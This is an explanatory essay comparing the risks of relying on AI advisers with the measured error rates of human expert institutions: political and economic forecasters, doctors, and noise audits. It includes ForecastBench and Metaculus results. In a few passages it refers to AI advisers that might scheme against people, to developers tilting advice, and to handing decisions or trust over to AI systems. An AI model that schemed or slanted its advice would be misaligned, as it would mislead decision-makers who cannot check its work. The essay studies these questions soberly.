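# The risk of relying on AI advisers compared with the fallibility of human expert institutions

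## What is being compared, and against what baseline?

Governments, firms and individuals rely on experts for questions they cannot settle themselves, and they increasingly ask AI systems to forecast events, analyse evidence and recommend decisions on the same questions. Some writers hope that this advice will help humanity avoid its worst mistakes. Others worry that it will leave everyone dependent on systems whose honesty and competence few people can check. A common reply is that people already depend on agencies, professions and scientific panels that are sometimes biased or wrong. Whether AI advice adds a risk or replaces a comparable one therefore depends on how these two fallible sources of advice differ.

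Suppose a health ministry learns of a new respiratory virus in one of its cities. Within a week, the minister must decide whether to close schools, restrict travel or wait for better data. Ordinarily she convenes a panel of epidemiologists, hospital managers and economists, who read the case reports, argue, and give her a recommendation. Now suppose she instead gives the same reports to an AI system, which forecasts hospital admissions under each option and recommends one, and that she still signs the order herself.

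The panel, like an agency, a profession or an intelligence service, is a *human expert institution*, meaning an organised source of expert advice made up of people. The system is an *AI adviser*, meaning an AI system whose forecasts, analysis or recommendations people use to make decisions that formally remain theirs. The *baseline* is the risk that would exist if the minister, and everyone in a similar position, made the same decisions on human expert advice alone. It assumes the panel as it actually performs, not a flawless one. If the panel meets two days late because members are travelling, and softens its report to spare the ministry embarrassment, the baseline includes the delay and the softening.

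In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, imagined how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone with AI advisers at every level of government. By his account, in the real pandemic the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test for the virus while preventing others from testing, and European governments haggled over vaccine prices and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they "saved". With AI advisers, national leaders would have had an early forecast of how an uncontained outbreak would harm them. Local officials, who might otherwise play down bad news to protect their careers, could have followed the system's recommendation and cited it if anyone tried to blame them. This thought experiment assumes that the advice is accurate and that people can tell it is. Shulman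 called the ability of different parties to trust in the AI's honesty a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin".

The minister in these examples takes the system's advice but does not let it close the schools without her approval, which would be delegation. In practice the line can blur. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses "decision-handoff" both for cases in which AI systems decide autonomously and for cases in which a human is technically in the loop but basically does whatever the AI recommends. Its analogy is a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. A commenter on the draft raised a case closer to the minister's, in which a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings. The commenter suggested that this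 starts to look like decision-handoff in disguise. The minister's signature on an order is therefore weak evidence that she made the decision herself. Better evidence would be how often she departs from the recommendation and whether she has any independent grounds for doing so.

### The time of perils and the dispute over trust

Much of the concern about AI advisers comes from people who think that the next decades or centuries are unusually dangerous. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, this risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Writers often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that humanity had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk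 of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the period lasts. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two perilous centuries (0.8 × 0.8) but only about an 11% chance of surviving ten. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that the predicted fall in risk is well supported, partly because neither Sagan nor Ord explains in any detail how humanity would become wise enough.

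AI advice is one candidate for filling that gap. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, predicts that listening to AI advisers "could avert the apocalypse". He has in mind an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that might begin once AI systems can design more capable AI systems. He argues that advisers would counsel against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous, provided that people trust them, they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and those methods are shared widely enough for people and systems to trust one another's reasoning. Humanity could then coordinate around the advice. Goldhaber acknowledges that much could go wrong. For example, advisers could entrench what their users already believe, and developers could have a commercial reason to tilt the advice away from warnings about catastrophe.

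A more ambitious version gives AI a larger role. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes it as the view that existential risk is high mainly because of *misalignment*, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. It cites Ord's estimates of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century and a roughly 3% chance from engineered pandemics. On this view, aligned AI then ends the perilous period by removing both the threat from misaligned AI and the others. Rethink Priorities broke the case for putting this prospect above all other causes into 18 premises and thought it reasonable to give the whole a low credence. Still, anyone who accepts even part of this picture sees AI as both the chief danger and the chief remedy, so they understandably care a lot about whether AI advisers can be trusted.

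Their worry can be put as a short argument:

1. Getting through the time of perils takes good decisions on questions that decision-makers cannot check for themselves.
2. If they rely on AI advice for those decisions, the outcome depends on whether the AI advisers are honest and competent.
3. So reliance on AI advisers moves existential risk onto the advisers' trustworthiness.

People who favour relying on AI support the second premise, as do people who fear it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers a much fuller kind of reliance, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of managing AI risk and making strategic decisions. It argues that for this to go well, the systems must not be scheming against people, and they must be aligned and competent even on messy tasks where nobody can check the output effectively. A minister who only takes advice is less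 exposed, but if she acts on advice she cannot evaluate, she needs much the same two conditions to hold.

Sceptics of the worry answer with an argument of about the same length:

1. Decision-makers have never been able to check most of what experts tell them.
2. So the outcome of their decisions has always depended on someone's honesty and competence.
3. AI advice therefore changes whom they trust, and the dependence itself is old.

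It is hard to deny that people depend on experts for much of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that he believed far too many things to gather the evidence for each, since much of it is available only after long training and "intellect is too small and life too short". Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, give the examples of a patient who relies on a doctor's diagnosis and a minister who relies on expert advisers. Trusting people also carries risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts from the problem of why a hearer should take a speaker's word at all, given that speakers can lie, deceive and make mistakes.

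A similar point came up in the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs*, which uses "trust-handoff" to mean giving AI systems the power to do people serious harm and relying on the systems not to use it. A commenter asked whether humans do this with one another all the time. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board and shareholders spend relatively little time on oversight. But the commenter thought "trust-handoff" described this arrangement poorly, because employees have such strong incentives not to destroy the company. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and admitted he was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The example offers some support to both sides of the present dispute. People depend on one another everywhere, but salaries, courts, rivals and reputations make that dependence tolerable, and it is an open question how well these would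 work on an AI adviser.

### From mistakes to expected harm

The two arguments are compatible. Risk can move onto AI advisers *and* have rested on human ones before; neither conclusion includes an amount. For the same reason, "AI advisers make mistakes" and "humans make mistakes too" are both true and settle nothing. What matters is the difference in expected harm between two ways of deciding, where expected harm is the damage from each possible error multiplied by its probability, summed over all of them:

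change in risk = expected harm with AI advice − expected harm at the baseline

A positive result means that AI advice adds risk, and a negative one that it removes some.

The comparison needs to include how much harm each error does, as well as how often each adviser is wrong. Imagine that a human panel gets 20 decisions in 100 wrong, and that each error does one unit of harm before someone corrects it. An AI adviser gets 10 wrong, but its errors stay in place longer and do three units each. The AI adviser then causes 30 units of harm and the panel 20, although the AI adviser is wrong half as often. If each of its errors did one and a half units instead, the AI adviser would cause 15 units, less than the panel. These figures are invented, but we can't rule out either result in advance for the real case.

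Writers who favour far greater reliance on AI also accept a comparative standard. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for eventually giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions, and holds that the result need not be ideal because "it must only beat the alternative". The proposal's conditions include strong evidence of alignment and a trial period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. But the alternative may not remain practical. Redwood Research expects that avoiding deference to AI systems will become increasingly uncompetitive as they grow more capable. If that is right, a ministry may one day find human advice alone too slow. Human advice alone would still be the baseline for measuring the risk that AI advice had added or removed, even if nobody could return to it.

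In the outbreak example, the size of the difference depends on six quantities:

- how often the advice is wrong;
- which way it leans, since an adviser that habitually underestimates outbreaks does a different kind of damage from one that exaggerates them;
- how far errors coincide, or *error correlation*: the extent to which two advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction;
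- how many decisions a mistake reaches, which may be one ministry's or forty;
- how fast it spreads from a recommendation into action;
- how long it stays undiscovered.

These quantities interact. A mistake that reaches forty ministries may do little harm if one of them notices it the next morning, but a great deal if all forty close the wrong hospitals before anyone notices. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that detection favours people, because the fallibility of human experts is "comparatively more detectable". Others, including Shulman, expect that AI systems could be more transparent than humans. Either view could be right without settling the whole comparison.

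### Bias, noise and the Brier score

Researchers use a few standard terms for the first two quantities. Suppose the city will need 1,000 hospital beds, and three epidemiologists who read the same reports estimate 800, 1,000 and 1,200. This scatter between judgements of the same case that ought to agree is called *noise*. A minister who relies on only one of the estimates may be misled, but the average of the three is exactly right.

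*Bias* is error that leans the same way across many judgements. If the three had estimated 1,190, 1,200 and 1,210, they would have agreed almost perfectly while all overshooting by about 200, and averaging would not have helped. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, a measure of the scatter. This is 0 + 26,667 for the scattered panel and 40,000 + 67 for the panel that agrees, which is therefore further from the truth. Similarly, a single AI system that gives every ministry the same answer removes the scatter between ministries but not its own bias. Squared error also treats 200 beds too many, which waste money, the same as 200 too few, which may lead to deaths.

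For yes-or-no questions, forecasters commonly use the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An adviser who gives an 80% chance that the hospitals will overflow scores 0.04 if they do, since (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if they do not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Evaluators can use the score to compare a panel and an AI system on the same questions, but it weights every question equally, so following the adviser with the better score can still lead to worse results. An adviser who puts 1% on a catastrophe that then occurs scores 0.98 on that question, but across a thousand questions the miss adds less than 0.001 to the average.

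### Replacement, addition and use inside the institution

So far the minister has consulted either the panel or the AI adviser. This is replacement, and it is the simplest arrangement to analyse because the harm from one source of advice takes the place of the harm from the other, so the subtraction above applies directly.

She could also consult both. An AI adviser that makes many mistakes may still be worth adding if its mistakes differ from the panel's, because a disagreement between them gives her a reason to look again before she signs. If they make the same mistakes, their agreement makes her more confident but does little to improve her decision. The benefit also depends on how she uses the two reports. Lange contrasts two policies for an individual who consults a reliable AI system. Under "AI Preemptionism", the system's output replaces the person's own reasons for or against a belief.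 Under a "total evidence" view, which he defends, the output is one more reason to weigh with the rest. A ministry that keeps its panel but treats the system's output as final has in effect replaced the panel with the AI adviser.

The hardest arrangement to assess is a panel that itself uses the AI adviser. Its epidemiologists ask a system to summarise the case reports, run the projections and draft the recommendation. Officials in several governments already use AI for summaries and drafts. The minister receives one document signed by the panel's members, and she cannot tell from it whether they caught the system's errors or passed them on. The longer a panel works this way, the harder it becomes to say how well its members would do unaided. To estimate this baseline, researchers must use older records or set up a panel that works without AI.

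## How often are human expert institutions wrong?

Researchers have compared expert judgements with outcomes since at least the 1950s, usually one profession at a time. Their results differ too much for one figure to be the baseline. Experts have a poor record at forecasting political and economic change and a mixed one in medicine, while weather forecasters do very well.

### Forecasting politics and the economy

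The best-known study of political experts is *Expert Political Judgment*, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. The project ran for almost 20 years. In the basic format, which Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed.

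Tetlock compared the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts and with a simple rule that predicted more of the same. In the long run, the chimpanzee would choose each of three possible outcomes equally often. The average expert did only a bit better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the rule, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. This average combined one group that would have clearly lost to the chimpanzee with another that would have beaten it and sometimes narrowly beaten the rule.

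Many readers remember Tetlock's original study of expert forecasts only for comparing experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues object that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The original study found that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields on the specialists' own subjects, but it did not show that they were no better than chance. The economist Bryan Caplan has also argued that the design was hard on the experts. Difficult questions with only three plausible answers favour random guessing, because an expert gets no credit for knowing that an economy won't grow by a million per cent next year. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that Berkeley undergraduates performed horribly on the same task, a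 result that people rarely mention. But he thinks the fair comparison is with a simple forecasting rule, and the experts still do badly by that standard.

Expertise seems to help with some political questions and not with others. Tetlock and his co-authors scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Participants had estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and, in 1997 only, that various borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. There were only four nuclear specialists in 1988, eleven in 1997 and nine border specialists, and the researchers had asked everyone for quick guesses. Still, the results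 make it hard to claim that expertise is either useless or reliable for long-range forecasting.

Recessions allow a more uniform test because forecasters face the same question every year. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts of economic growth with the results for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, and counts it as missed if the forecast was for growth. There were 153 recessions and 1,153 country-years without one. The table gives the paper's counts for the average of private forecasters and for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

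| Date of forecast | Recessions missed by private forecasters (of 153) | Recessions missed by the IMF (of 153) | Private forecasters' false alarms (of 1,153) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 |

In the April before a recession, private forecasters overestimated growth by an average of nearly six percentage points. Their April forecasts were right about whether a recession would occur in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88.1%. Never predicting a recession would have been right 88.3% of the time. Advisers with an error rate of 12% can therefore miss almost every event their clients most need to hear about.

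The figure of 148 slightly overstates forecasters' failure, because a forecaster who sees a one-in-four chance of recession may still reasonably predict growth, and a single growth figure hides that doubt. This excuse is much weaker for the 35 recessions that the consensus still missed in October of the recession year. An and colleagues consider whether economists lack the information to predict recessions or the incentive, since being wrong may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than being right would help it. They lean towards a lack of information, partly because forecasters also miss strong booms. They also found that forecasts improved somewhat over time. In April of the recession year, private forecasters were still missing 45 of the 70 recessions before the Great Recession, but only 24 of the 83 in the later period.

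Even for one institution, the measured error rate depends on which cases the researcher includes. The IMF had forecast just over half of the recessions in the table by April of the year they occurred. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a broader count by an analyst named Brigden, in which the IMF had forecast fewer than a quarter of downturns by the same point.

### Missed diagnoses

Hospitals have no complete record of the diagnoses their doctors miss, so Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated indirectly how many people diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable each year. They took the yearly number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, from hospital and cancer-registry data. They multiplied this by the share of cases that doctors diagnose late or not at all, and then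 by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. Finally, they scaled the result up to cover other diseases.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a missed or late diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of these people die. When they counted cases more cautiously, the total fell to 549,000. The share of errors that cause serious harm is one of the weaker inputs because it comes from five studies with a total of 1,216 errors. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows how many of these patients a prompt diagnosis would have saved. On the other hand, they counted only missed and late diagnoses, so the total leaves out patients harmed by treatment for a disease they did not have.

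Doctors missed an average of 11.1% of vascular events, infections and cancers, but the rate varied widely by disease, from 1.5% for heart attacks to 17.5% for strokes and 62.1% for spinal abscesses. An AI system that missed 10% of cases of each disease would therefore miss far fewer spinal abscesses than doctors did, but more than six times as many heart attacks.

The error rate depends as much on the denominator as on the disease. Most people who visit a doctor have nothing dangerous, and Americans make over a billion healthcare visits a year, so the chance of serious harm from misdiagnosis on any one visit is below 0.1%. Other researchers have counted all diagnostic errors, harmful or not. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of US emergency department visits involve one. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports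 errors in 52 of the 347 patients reviewed, or 15%, though the harm was major in only five. Any of these figures could be called the error rate of doctors, so someone could make an AI system look good or bad by choosing which one to compare it with.

### Disagreement between experts

Many expert judgements can never be checked against an outcome. A loan officer almost never learns whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid. Researchers can still measure the noise in such judgements by giving several experts the same case and seeing how much their answers differ. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit.

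*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits at two financial services organisations. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals in one organisation and 50 in the other each spent half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them. The participants did not know that the study was about consistency. For each pair of people, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two, so assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. The average difference was 48% in one organisation and 60% in the other, while executives had expected 5% to 10%.

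Kahneman's later book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, also called *Noise*, reports similar results from other professions. In an audit at an insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same policy typically differed by 55%, and two adjusters who assessed the same claim by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. In a study of criminal sentencing described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. Individual experts are also inconsistent. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61.

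A noise audit shows how much can depend on who happens to handle a case, though it cannot detect bias. Kahneman and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of one firm, received two very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. Most customers get only one quote, so they can't make that comparison. A minister with one scientific panel likewise cannot know what a different panel would have told her.

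Averaging several experts' judgements would remove much of this noise. If their errors are independent, the average of four judgements has half the typical scatter of one. But four judgements take four times the work, and organisations that assign each case to one professional don't get this benefit.

### Experts against formulas

Noise helps to explain why simple formulas often match or outperform expert judgement. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the information about a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. According to Aegisdottir (2006), the statistical methods were at least as accurate in all but one study.

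*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the much larger set of later studies comparing formulas with professionals in predicting health and human behaviour. The formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than the professionals. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the professionals were, and it was larger when the information included a clinical interview.

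The formulas can be simple. Kahneman and colleagues describe rules that give equal weight to six to eight obviously relevant variables, such as a borrower's assets and debts. In many settings, these rules are about as accurate as statistical models fitted to past outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the main advantage of any formula is consistency, because the same inputs always produce the same answer.

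Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors can predict about as well as statistical models. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared the two at predicting patients' outcomes. On a scale of how well they told higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models' median score was 0.73 and the doctors' was 0.71. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and the rest showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20% chance happened closer to 20% of the time, but only four studies compared this. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias. An earlier review of diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical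 Prediction Rules* (2015), concluded that formulas were rarely better than doctors' judgement.

These reviews cover different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict Grove and colleagues. A doctor at the bedside may also notice things that nobody has entered into the formula. Overall, the literature gives little support to the idea that experts generally outperform formulas, and somewhat more to the reverse. An AI adviser that outperforms a professional may therefore have achieved no more than a one-page formula could have decades ago.

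### Where experts do well

Weather services are the usual example of human institutions that forecast accurately and know how far to trust their own forecasts. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few years she has thousands of such results to learn from. This fits Kahneman and colleagues' account of skill in chess and driving, which people acquire through long practice in a predictable environment with immediate and clear feedback. Small errors in the initial measurements still make detailed forecasts unreliable within weeks. Forecasters also depend heavily on computer models, so their record partly reflects people working with machines.

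Aviation safety bodies face a harder problem because crashes alone are too rare to learn much from, so they also study near misses. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a scheme run by NASA. Accident investigators publish their findings, so every airline can learn from one airline's crash. Aviation thus has many cases to learn from despite having few disasters, but only because people have reason to report errors they could have hidden.

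Most expert institutions get much less feedback. Countries in the recession study were in recession about one year in eight, so an economist who follows one country may see only a handful of recessions in a career. An emergency doctor who sends a stroke patient home may never hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital. Experience seems to do little to make up for missing feedback, since professionals with at least five years in the job disagreed with one another by 46% and 62% in the two noise audits, about as much as their colleagues did. Kahneman and colleagues observe that long experience nevertheless makes people more confident. The minister's epidemiologists have good data on seasonal flu, but for a new virus they have few earlier cases to learn from and perhaps a week to decide.

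### Which humans?

Even within a single field, accuracy depends on whether one measures individuals or groups. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known.

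*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

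If an AI adviser had entered and scored half a standard deviation better than the typical participant, it would have beaten the typical expert but lost to the group's median answer. Newspapers could truthfully report either that AI outperforms human experts or the reverse, depending on which comparison they used.

Superforecasters and domain experts tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. Both underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. On average, they gave a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the domain experts were further off. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and the actual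 figure of 0.01 million. Accuracy on these short-run questions was almost unrelated to participants' estimates of existential risk, so it is little help in deciding whose estimates to believe.

A third possible baseline is the institution's final advice, after colleagues have reviewed and debated the draft. This is what a minister receives, but most of the studies above didn't measure it. Tetlock scored individuals, and the noise audits recorded judgements before anyone had checked them. The IMF's published forecasts are closer to final advice, and they missed almost exactly as many recessions as private forecasters did. Internal review can catch one analyst's mistake, but it helps less when the reviewers share the analyst's assumptions, as many did about Iraq's supposed weapons programmes before the 2003 war.

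The appropriate baseline for an AI adviser depends on who would otherwise have given the advice. A national health ministry may have a panel of leading epidemiologists who correct one another, while a small clinic at night may have one tired doctor with no specialist to call. A moderately accurate AI adviser could reduce errors in the clinic and increase them in the ministry, even if it performed equally well in both.

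## Are AI advisers wrong less often on the same questions?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast events a few months ahead about as well as top human forecasters. In several studies, they also diagnosed patients from written records at least as accurately as doctors. There is much less evidence about the advice the health minister needs, such as how closing the schools would affect hospital admissions.

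### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) created ForecastBench to measure how well AI systems forecast. It uses a regularly renewed set of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices and interest rates. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One of these was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

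In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

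"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute estimated that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.41). The data therefore gave no reason to reject the assumption of equal accuracy. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, also well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

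A small test often fails to detect a real difference. Ten tosses will rarely reveal that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. To establish parity, researchers would have to choose the smallest gap that matters and show that the true gap is smaller. The institute did not claim to have done this, and described the results only as more consistent with parity than with AI outperformance. The human side of the comparison is also fairly small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved market questions, which carry as much weight in their overall score as 521 dataset questions.

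The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering newer questions since. To adjust for difficulty on a market question, the institute takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute treats an AI system with the same adjusted score on its own questions as equally skilled.

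The comparison works only if the market is about as hard to beat on one set of questions as on the other. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when its forecast is uncertain, so a different mix of questions could distort the result. When Dominus corrected for this, the superforecasters' score barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. That suggests this particular distortion is small, but the institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

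Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and research has found that teams outperform individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even a basic job for a client involves 16 or more. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but these are good reasons to doubt that AI has caught up with superforecasters at their best. They matter less to a ministry that would otherwise ask its usual experts, few of whom work like superforecasters.

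Another objection is that entrants see a recent market price for each market question and can easily get a decent score by repeating it. Good Judgment cites the benchmark's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus compared the market price with the forecasts of all 527 entrants that had enough resolved questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat it at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Dominus thinks it fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The benchmark also scores entrants against a price ten days newer and slightly more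 accurate than the one they saw, which made the market a little harder to beat.

The doubt about beating the market also applies to the superforecasters, because they had seen the prices too. One of them explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed about right. But some AI systems depend heavily on seeing the price. ForecastBench runs simple baseline models with and without the market price in their prompts. On a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50, Dominus found that these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The leading entrants can also search for information, so they may do much better than the baseline models when they have no price. The minister would still want to know how well they do, because there is probably no market on whether her city's hospitals will run out of beds.

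The Financial Times tried a different comparison, on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. This is some evidence that superforecasters add judgement of their own, but it covers one narrow subject they have practised a lot.

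A new round of superforecasts would resolve part of the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids some of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site, and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots answer the same new questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

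100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those the teams gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. If the event happens after the professionals said 80% and the bots said 70%, the bots score about −13.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20.03 is equivalent to giving 65% to something the professionals gave 80%, and a score of −0.26 to giving it 79.8%. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out chance (two-sided p = 0.935). Results vary a lot from question to question, so either team could still be somewhat better, but the large gap of 2025 has gone. In July 2026, Good Judgment was still quoting Metaculus as saying that its professionals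 led "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 contests but not of the latest one.

When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The choice of bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a ministry that chose its AI adviser carelessly could easily get one that was clearly worse than the professionals.

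In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the contest covers only four months. Luck also matters, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out after the spring contest, in which humans came first and second and an AI system third over about fifty questions. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in the newsletter Telling the Future that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The forecaster still thinks that AI agents are now close to human performance, after thinking the opposite a year earlier.

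Most of the leading systems are specialised forecasting tools. A minister who asks an ordinary chatbot is using a weaker system, although Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind. Specialised tools can be cheap to build. The winner of the September cup estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

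Superforecasters and Metaculus professionals are also much better forecasters than the advisers available to most decision-makers. Tetlock's political experts did slightly worse than a rule that predicted no change. An AI system that ties with the best human forecasters on short-range public questions is therefore probably at least as accurate on those questions as the people a ministry would normally ask. This may not hold for advisers with private information, such as an intelligence service with sources inside a foreign government, because contest questions depend mostly on public information.

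Human forecasters have a longer record than AI systems. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Across 12 subjects, the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The best AI systems have been competitive for only a few seasons, so we don't yet know whether they have similar biases.

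### Doctors and written cases

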